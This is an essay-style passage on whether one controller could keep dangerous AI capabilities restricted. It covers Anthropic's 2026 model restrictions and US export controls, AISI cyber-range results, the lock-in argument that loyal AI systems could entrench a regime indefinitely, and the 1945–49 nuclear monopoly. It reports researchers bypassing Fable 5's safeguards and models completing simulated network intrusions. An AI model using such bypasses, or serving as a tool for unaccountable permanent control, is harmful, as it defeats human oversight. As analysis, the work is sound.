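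Anthropic restricted its most capable models to varying degrees between April and July 2026. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It did not plan to release the model to the public. Instead, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes giving access to eleven organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. They would use the model to find and repair flaws in such software. It had already found flaws, including one that was 27 years old. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations, many of them in power, water and health care, from more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

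Anthropic was the controller in this period. It consulted American officials but chose the members and set the security requirements they had to meet. One company therefore had a large say in whose software got the best available inspection first.

On June 9 Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5, the same model underneath, went to the general public with classifiers that blocked requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity and passed most of them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing it because it felt more confident in its safeguards. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet produced safeguards strong enough for such a release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.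 Anthropic remained the controller under this arrangement, which was close to what Phoenix and Treder had in mind: a restricted version for everyone and a fuller one for people the controller trusted.

That changed three days later. Fortune (2026) reported that on June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone.

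The government was now the controller, but a rather limited one. It could forbid Anthropic to offer the models, but it couldn't offer them itself because it didn't have the weights. American citizens lost access, though the government hadn't required that, because Anthropic couldn't carry out the narrower order.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that many less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that a standard this strict would halt nearly all new releases by every company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Transformer, a publication about AI, also objected that the decision followed no formal test or agreed threshold, and that it was hard to tell whether the motive was safety or dislike of the company. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to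 block unsafe models, but wanted a law to set out how.

According to a University of Surrey press release, users in allied countries lost access without warning, and legal commentators called this the first use of export controls on a live AI service. If Phoenix and Treder were right about black markets, a sudden withdrawal like this also reduces safety, because it gives foreign users a good reason to want an open-weight model, which no American official can switch off.

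On June 26 the government allowed a set of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the classifier also refused more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised officials early access to important new models and their safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. Anthropic again decided who could use its models and for what, but it now knew that the government could stop the service in an evening. In October it opened three tiers of access for security professionals.

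*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In early August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for such models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. If so, the government has become something like a controller of the most capable American models, though the companies still make the decisions it leaves to them.

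A developer can restrict access to its own model, but not to anyone else's. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, including Chinese ones. Anthropic could keep its own weights secret and serve a restricted version, and the government could compel it to restrict that version further, but neither could stop a laboratory in Beijing from building a model with the same abilities and giving it away.

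### How long did the restriction matter?

AISI can compare models over time by testing them on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 out of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The network has deliberate weaknesses and nobody defending it, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do against a well-run bank.

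By early May, AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete the network too. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview soon succeeded in 6. If the restriction had depended on Anthropic being the only holder, it would have lasted about a month at most.

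Holding back the capability didn't depend on only one company having it, because OpenAI also kept its weights private and put safeguards on the public version. Two companies can hold back a capability as well as one can if both do it. The date when somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model matters more, because users can then remove any safeguards it has.

In June the best open-weight model at hacking was China's GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 of the 32 on average. Mythos Preview had averaged 22 in April. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and announced that its weights would follow within days. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. Another test,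 ExploitBench, measures how far a model can turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on it, while the leading American models averaged 76. The American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

In late July, the restriction still seemed to be keeping a good deal of capability out of general circulation. Kimi K3 did worse than even Mythos Preview had in April, averaging 17 steps rather than 22 and completing one attempt rather than three. Four publicly available closed models had also completed the network, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts, but their makers could still withdraw the models or apply safeguards to them.

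In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If the July gap also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have been due between August and November. But AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

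A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can still try to restrict the model by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. AISI reported in October that this had worked well for open-weight protein models, but that the restriction might not survive if someone else trained the model further. A sealed nanofactory with the same weakness would be safe only until its owner retrained it.

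### A lead that keeps moving

While open models were catching up with Mythos Preview, the best closed models were also improving. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for its coming model, Astra. OpenAI rates a model Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

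On December 1 AISI reported on GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with stronger security and no planted way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed every time.

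These results should be discounted somewhat. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, though they still had no passwords. There was also no security team to evade. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. But he added that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

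The public can use GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on, although OpenAI rates it as Critical. Controlled distribution therefore now covers a considerably more dangerous capability than the one Anthropic thought too risky to release in April. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Haigh expects open-weight models to reach this level during 2027. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports a more cautious statement from AISI that they may do so. If Haigh is right, the present restriction will matter for between one and thirteen months.

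Companies that restrict AI in this way must keep renewing their lead, and if the gap stays as short as AISI found it, each capability they hold back will become generally available some months later. How much the delay helps depends on how people use it. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, and Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. But Anthropic wrote that progress was by then limited by how quickly flaws could be checked, reported and repaired, rather than found. Haigh now advises organizations to repair exposed systems within hours and to disconnect old ones that they can't repair or monitor. A large bank can get a lot done in half a year, but a small water company that runs a pump on unmaintained software may be able to do little more than disconnect it.

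Software is a favourable case for a temporary restriction because its flaws can usually be repaired. A city's vulnerability to Bostrom's easy nukes can't be, so keeping secret how to make them for six months would mostly delay the explosions by six months.

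## What would have to be true for such control to last?

A controller that has to keep something like easy nukes from everyone else can't manage with a lead of a few months. It has to stay in charge for as long as the danger exists, which could be for good. At least seven things would have to be true:

1. The controller has a lead large enough to overrule all its rivals together.
2. It can find hidden projects.
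3. It can stop the projects it finds, and is willing to.
4. Its own officials, soldiers and machines can't overthrow it.
5. When a leader dies or leaves, power passes to a successor without a fight.
6. The successor wants what the founder wanted.
7. Enough people consent to the arrangement, or the controller can do without their consent.

These conditions affect one another. For example, a controller with an enormous lead can safely overlook a few hidden projects, and one that needs no human staff has fewer insiders to fear.

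### Getting far enough ahead

Whether the first AGI project could overrule everybody else depends partly on who runs it. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to succeed, because the company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. (In June 2026 a single order from the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models offline.) A government project has no such overseer, so only other countries could check it. A consortium of governments would be harder to stop, because it would have more military power than any one member, could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer strong countries outside.

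On this account, the project becomes a de facto world government once no outsider can stop it. Forethought would still prefer a consortium, because the other members could resist if one turned authoritarian. A consortium would therefore have the strongest internal checks, but the rest of the world would also be least able to oppose it.

A country might also get ahead without threatening anyone. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, considers whether the leader in AI could become so rich that the others no longer mattered. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. After AGI, however, growth might keep speeding up as AI systems and robots built more AI systems and robots, and a country with a head start would then pull further ahead.

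To see why, suppose two economies follow the same growth path, one a year behind the other. The leader's output is always the follower's multiplied by the leader's growth factor over the past year. At 3 per cent growth, the leader stays 3 per cent bigger. If output doubles every year, the leader stays twice as big. To produce 99 per cent of their combined output, the leader would have to grow ninety-nine-fold in a year, doubling about every eight weeks. With a three-year head start, it would need to grow between four- and five-fold a year, which is still far faster than any growth in economic history.

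In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, published in Forethought's newsletter, Davidson concludes that the leading country could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of world output, but only if it tried hard to. Trade and copying normally help followers catch up, so the leader would have to restrain both. One reader commented that this would be easier than it sounds, because once AI systems in a data centre do the research, no human employee would know the secrets well enough to leak them and no human spy could get a job there. The reader also thought that even a small nation could outgrow the world with a big enough head start, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

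That is a large proviso, and Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of the analysis. Other governments would see one country pulling ahead in economic statistics for years, and some of them have nuclear weapons. A country that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would probably have to make itself safe from attack first.

### How quickly does a lead wear away?

A controller can stay ahead and still lose its monopoly on a particular capability, because the capability gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI performance about sixfold a year. If the price of computing stays the same, a project that costs C₀ today will cost

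C(t) = C₀ / 6^t

after t years. A $1 billion project therefore comes down to $1 million after ln 1,000 / ln 6 years, or about 3.9.

The rate is uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an older estimate of threefold a year for training, and cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after training add another factor of three, which would make ninefold a year in all. The table shows how long the cost of a $1 billion project would take to fall to lower levels at each rate.

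| Yearly fall in cost | To $100 million | To $10 million | To $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| Ninefold | 1.0 years | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |

A few governments and companies can spend $1 billion on a project, while many thousands of organizations can spend $1 million. The calculation assumes that outsiders learn or rediscover the better methods, so a controller could slow the fall in outsiders' costs by keeping its own methods secret. It could also make computing more expensive by restricting the supply of chips.

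The United States has a very large lead over China in chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, which has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this was about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, that fourteenfold gap amounts to a lead of only about a year and a half, after which a data centre the size of Horinger could train a model that needs all of Colossus 2 today.

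The gap in chip production is wider. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives a gap in total computing output of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly projects that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

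Even a 200-fold gap equals only about three years of efficiency gains at the sixfold annual rate. The real delay may be shorter, since Chinese companies also use foreign chips and learn from other people's research. Their open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones at hacking this summer.

Whether any of this threatens the controller depends on the kind of danger. Once other people have a model that can design a plague, having a much better one does little for the controller unless it also has a defence or can stop them. In a war, however, the controller's lead over the other side still matters, and the controller benefits from cheaper AI too. An arrangement could therefore keep its controller in power for decades and still fail to keep the world stable, which was the reason for having it.

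### Finding the hidden projects, and stopping them

Large AI projects are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's computing load at 170 megawatts, partly from satellite pictures and a model of how much power its cooling equipment could support. Small projects are easier to hide. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, $1 million would rent about 700 H100s for a month. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, the chips would draw about 1.5 megawatts, which many ordinary businesses also use.

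A satellite can't show what a data centre is computing either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that, without better information, the American government cannot know how China is using its computing power, and recommends something like banks' "know your customer" checks. Encryption makes monitoring even harder, and Bostrom thinks cryptography could make some kinds of singleton less likely, particularly those that rely on strong central control.

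A controller that monitors widely will get many false alarms, even with an accurate test. If 10 out of 10,000 small data centres house forbidden projects and the test is right 99 per cent of the time, it will flag about 10 real projects and 100 harmless data centres. Inspectors could tell them apart if the owners let them in, but if a country refuses inspection, the controller must either tolerate a possible weapons project or attack a site that is probably harmless, such as a hospital's computer room.

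A controller that is able to stop a rival may still choose not to. When the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, which the Soviet Union first tested in 1949. A controller that refuses to kill engineers on the suspicion that they are building a rival technology is in one way more benevolent than one that would, but it is also more likely to lose its monopoly.

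### How rulers lose power

A controller that has dealt with its rivals can still be removed by its own staff. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Milan Svolik examined how authoritarian leaders lost power between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left by a constitutional process such as an election. He could establish the cause in 303 cases. Regime insiders removed 205 of these leaders, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

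Svolik starts from the fact that hardly any dictator can govern alone. The dictator needs generals, party officials or rich families and promises them a share of power, but no court can enforce the promise. The allies can protect themselves only by threatening a coup. They hesitate because a failed coup is likely to be fatal, and a bold ruler can use their hesitation to take a little more power. Few rulers get away with this many times, but those who do, as Stalin did, become too strong for their allies to threaten.

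The dangers then change. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) looks at rulers who had held power for at least 20 years, most of whom had presumably won that contest already. Since the Cold War, 31 per cent of such rulers have died in office, revolts have ousted 24 per cent and coups only 10 per cent. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Svolik leaves out natural deaths and covers the Cold War, when coups were more common. But they fit his account, in which the main threat to a controller is at first its colleagues and later natural death.

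How a ruler came to power also seems to matter. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* reports that 158 of the 308 leaders who took power irregularly between 1945 and 2015 (51 per cent) also lost it irregularly, compared with 14.5 per cent of other leaders. Coups happen mostly in countries that have had them before, so seizing power may not itself be the cause. Even if it isn't, a controller who took over a technology by force would have shown everyone else how to do it.

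Economic failure usually works through one of these other causes. Romania's Nicolae Ceauşescu imposed nearly a decade of severe shortages, and in December 1989 the crowd at a rally he had called turned against him. He promised higher salaries and then ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Hunger drove the protests, but he fell because the army refused to go on using force as they spread. Soldiers arrested him within three days and shot him and his wife after a summary trial.

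The economist Bryan Caplan focused on the harshest regimes in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In a preview for Econlib (2005), he noted that the main ones did not last very long. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany less than 13 years after it began. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and its Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and moved towards a market economy. Caplan asked whether totalitarian rule has to be brief or whether the world had been lucky.

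### The problem of the heir

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain that most autocrats avoid naming a successor because an heir can gather supporters and take over early. In 2019 Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev, after 29 years as president, handed the office to his chosen heir and kept much of his power as chairman of the Security Council. During the protests of January 2022, the heir forced him out of that post and arrested his allies. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing for his wife to succeed him. Syria's Hafez al-Asad groomed his eldest son for the presidency, but the son died in a car crash and Asad had to recall a younger one from medical training in London.

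Even so, a regime often survives its ruler's death. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports on a study by the same two researchers of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87 per cent of cases, against 43 per cent when dictators left in other ways. According to Good Authority, there were coups in the year of the leader's death in 6 per cent of cases, against 32 per cent after other exits. Part of the difference must be because rulers who die in office tend to have strong regimes already.

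When a regime does fall, freedom doesn't reliably follow. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) catalogued 280 autocratic regimes and found that about half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied rulers who had held power for 20 years or more. A year after the ruler's exit, the same regime was in power in 45 per cent of cases, a new autocracy in 31 per cent and a democracy in 24 per cent.

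But an organization can outlast its aims. The Communist parties of both the Soviet Union and China outlived their most murderous leaders and then changed course, and Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that repression generally eases in the five years after a long-serving autocrat goes. Such change is welcome in a tyranny, but a benevolent controller that also depended on mortal leaders would have to worry about its aims getting worse.

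Caplan thinks freer countries make the problem of aims worse for totalitarian rulers. To keep up with richer rivals, a regime must let its future leaders learn about the outside world, which may weaken their faith in the regime. He concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and that the great political danger is any movement towards world government, which would remove the rivals.

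### How advanced AI could remove the causes of collapse

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of aims for an extremely long time. Lock-in is a state of affairs that can no longer be changed from inside or outside. The paper goes through the usual causes of collapse one at a time and argues that AGI could remove each.

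Death is the simplest obstacle to lasting control. Software doesn't age, so a founder could hand authority to an AI system with suitable goals and never need another heir. Those goals then have to stay the same. People pass on their values by teaching, with uneven results, but a computer can copy a file exactly, keep copies in many places and repair any that become damaged. If each copy of a digit has a one in a thousand chance of changing between checks, a majority vote among three copies has about a three in a million chance of being wrong. With five copies, the chance is about one in 100 million.

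Storing goals exactly does not determine how to apply them to new situations, and a system that keeps learning might gradually come to interpret them differently. The remedy is to store the original system unchanged too, and run a fresh copy of it whenever a hard question arises or a later version needs checking. This would be like Americans being able to consult James Madison on every constitutional case, with his views unchanged by the earlier ones.

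The controller would also need protection from insiders and crowds. AI systems could replace soldiers, police officers, engineers and clerks. If they were designed to be reliably loyal, they would not plot against the controller, go on strike or refuse to fire on demonstrators. The controller then wouldn't need the allies that Svolik's dictators depend on. If the institution began with overwhelming economic and military power, no foreign rival could defeat it or discredit it by doing better. It could also survive natural disasters by spreading its machines widely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could very probably keep to its aims for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

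The argument is about what could be built and includes no prediction that anyone will build it. It also rests on two assumptions that are among the hardest to satisfy. The first is that the controller starts with overwhelming power, so the argument explains how a controller might keep its supremacy but not how it would gain it. The second is that designers can give AI systems the aims they intend. Majority voting among copies of a system protects against random damage that strikes each copy separately, but not against a mistake in the original, because every copy has the same mistake and votes for it. Somebody also has to decide whom the machines obey, and that person could use them to stage a coup.

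If those assumptions hold, though, I see no cause in the historical record that the argument leaves untouched.

 Death, coups, uprisings, foreign armies and economic decline would all lose most of their force.

### Does a controller need consent?

Ceauşescu needed the consent of his soldiers and, through them, of the crowd. A controller with a loyal machine army would need neither, but while gaining power it would still depend on people to build the data centres, supply the chips and not attack the sites. Consent therefore matters most at the beginning, and people who want a say in the arrangement would do well to ask for one then.

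Other countries also have to accept this control, or at least not be desperate. Forethought warns that governments outside the leading project might steal its models, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack it. It recommends giving them major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. The reassurances are harder to provide, because a controller strong enough to overrule everyone is also strong enough to break its word, and its promises become less believable as its lead grows.

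### Can anything guard against every threat?

Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires the power to prevent any threat to its supremacy. Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) objects that probably nothing can have that power, because some threats would destroy any agency no matter what it did. The most likely is the end of the universe, for example through heat death, when no usable energy remains and nothing can process information. Others are the exhaustion of some essential resource and a spontaneous change in the vacuum of space that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches.

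Taken literally, the objection succeeds, and no singleton can be perfect. But this matters little to anyone living under an imperfect one. The lock-in argument already allows for control to end when the stars die, and a tyranny that lasted until then would still be long enough to be a concern.

Ordinary threats that nobody has foreseen are a bigger problem for the controller. A controller with a 0.1 per cent chance of losing power each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and practically none of lasting a million. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to keep the yearly risk below about one in 1.4 million. No human institution's record could support such a figure, and a machine institution would have no record when people had to decide whether to trust it.

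### Lasting is not the same as being good

None of the listed conditions requires the controller to be benevolent. Good surveillance, loyal machines and unchanging aims would preserve a kind order and a cruel one equally well. In a post for Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. He admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork. He also warned that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could be preparing the way for a totalitarian one.

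One of Caplan's readers replied that a carefully planned world federation would be safer than an empire that arose by accident, partly because a would-be despot would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for emergency powers. This argument has some merit, but despots have often used enemies at home as the excuse instead.

Some proposals try to keep a good order correctable, even though this makes it less secure. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself, so that one could learn from another's success. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, which would make it harder for any one of them to gain a lasting lead.

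Forethought wants the first AGI project to have a temporary constitution, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. Intelsat, the international body that ran early communications satellites, began that way. People would design the permanent arrangement later, when they understood the problem better and had advanced AI to help. But Svolik's difficulty applies here too. If the project has become a world government by then, no higher authority can make it negotiate.

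Forethought's proposal for voting shows how hard it is to protect an arrangement without also protecting its faults. It would fix each member country's share of the votes, because AI might let a country multiply its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens, and outvote everybody else. But the shares would also stay fixed if populations changed for innocent reasons, so a country with a small fraction of the people could end up with most of the votes.

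## What did the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 show?

History offers one rough test of a single controller. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it exploded the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its own. Many American leaders thought the bomb was in good hands. In October 1945 President Truman told a crowd in New York that the country held its new power of destruction as "a sacred trust". Other governments had less reason to feel reassured. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) pointed out that their only security lay in America's peaceful intentions or in secret bomb projects of their own.

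### A plan to give the monopoly away

That document is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, led the committee that commissioned it in January 1946. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the five consultants who wrote it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, provided the expertise in physics.

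The consultants first considered outlawing the bomb and sending out inspectors, but unanimously rejected the idea. Producing atomic power involves much of the same work as producing a bomb, so an inspector would have to judge what a country meant to do with a legal reactor. Guarding a single uranium separation plant against diversion might take 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Few good scientists would want such a job, and less able ones might not recognise a factory that worked on an unfamiliar principle.

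Instead, an international Atomic Development Authority would own and run everything dangerous: uranium and thorium mines, separation plants, reactors that made plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including using radioactive tracers in medicine and running small research reactors and some power stations. This was controlled distribution, with uranium as the chokepoint, because no other natural material can sustain a chain reaction.

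The Authority's ownership was meant to make cheating easy to see. If only the Authority could mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. Inspectors would not have to trace the ore, as they would if countries were allowed to mine uranium for peaceful purposes.

The consultants also planned for the Authority's collapse. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries but would not try to defend them, since no guard it could field would stop the host country's army. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would know at once and could take over the plants on theirs. The first country would gain little, because they could all start making bombs at about the same time. The Authority would therefore not have been a singleton. Unlike most proposals for a single controller, this plan was designed so that the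 world could survive the Authority's overthrow.

The plan depended on the hope that licensed power stations could use "denatured" fuel, which contained an extra isotope to make it useless for bombs. The consultants admitted that a country could remove the isotope, but thought this would require a major effort, and that turning power station fuel into a few weapons might take two or three years. The public had doubts. Within two weeks of publication, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, called its leading scientists together to assess how much safety denaturing provided. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the idea speculative and says that history has not borne it out. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) notes that uranium also turned out to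 be more common than people had thought, and by the 1950s nobody could realistically have owned all the mines.

### Who disarms first?

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their plan in several ways. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the consultants had said nothing about enforcement because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for any country that built a bomb or seized a plant, and he wanted no great power to be able to veto it. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared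 in secret.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order: ban the bomb first and discuss controls afterwards.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority, with more mining and refining left to private firms | National governments |
| When America gives up its bombs | In the last stage, with no date | Once controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
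| Who punishes violators | Left open | The other countries, with no veto | Each country, under its own laws |

The veto attracted most of the attention. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called Baruch's clause "unrealistic". But the veto probably mattered little because, as American Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace pointed out, if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not anyone had a veto.

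The order of disarmament was a much harder problem. If the United States destroyed its bombs first and the Soviet Union had a hidden project, the Soviet Union might end up with the monopoly. If the Soviet Union opened its territory first, it would reveal to American bombers where its laboratories were, and the United States could abandon the agreement and keep its bombs. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and the Americans asked to see both before deciding whether to play. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

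Neither side changed its position. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. On 31 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not proceed without Soviet agreement. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) records that the negotiators admitted a stalemate in May 1948 and suspended their talks in November 1949.

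A more generous American offer would probably have failed too. After Hiroshima, Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Soviet documents show that Stalin followed the negotiations carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. By mid-1946 the American government had also lost hope and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of why the talks failed, but not the only reason. He thought the Americans had preached openness while guarding their secrets, and should have approached the Soviet leaders directly.

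### Why didn't the United States impose its terms?

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had refused what many Americans considered a generous offer. The United States did not use the bombs to force the Soviet Union to accept, partly because it had very few. It had about 7 at the end of 1946, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. In January 1946, military planners had chosen 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed that they would need 98 bombs, with another 98 in reserve. The bases the aircraft were to fly from had no pits for loading atomic bombs. Nobody knew the locations of the Soviet atomic plants well enough to target them reliably.

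Most of the American army had also gone home. If the bombing had not ended the war quickly, the Soviet army would probably have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe's crude estimate is that the war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens, hundreds of thousands or even millions of people among America's allies, and tens of thousands of American soldiers.

American officials also thought they had plenty of time. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He was counting partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he claimed in December 1945 had secured 97 per cent of output. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science policy, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union took just under five. Groves's mistake made the government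 less willing to trade the bomb for international control, but it also made an attack seem less urgent, so a correct estimate might have made either a deal or an attack more likely.

The United States was also reluctant to attack the Soviet Union. The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home, and some policymakers thought an unprovoked attack would violate American principles. Public support for a preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950, when the monopoly had already ended. It is hard to tell how much the moral objections mattered, because the United States also had too few bombs. It never had the chance to refuse an easy conquest, so its restraint is weak evidence about how the hypothetical state in Dialogue Review, which could disarm every other country without killing anyone, would behave.

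The bomb also gave the United States little influence short of war. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, took up international control after finding that the bomb did not help him bargain with the Soviet Union. Wu argues that the bomb was too powerful to use in the disputes of the time. While the United States had the only atomic bombs, communist governments took power across eastern Europe, the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, and the Chinese communists won most of their civil war.

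The United States therefore had a monopoly on a transformative technology but not control. It could not overrule the Soviet Union without consequences it was unwilling to accept, and it could not find the secret Soviet bomb project.

### The case for attacking first

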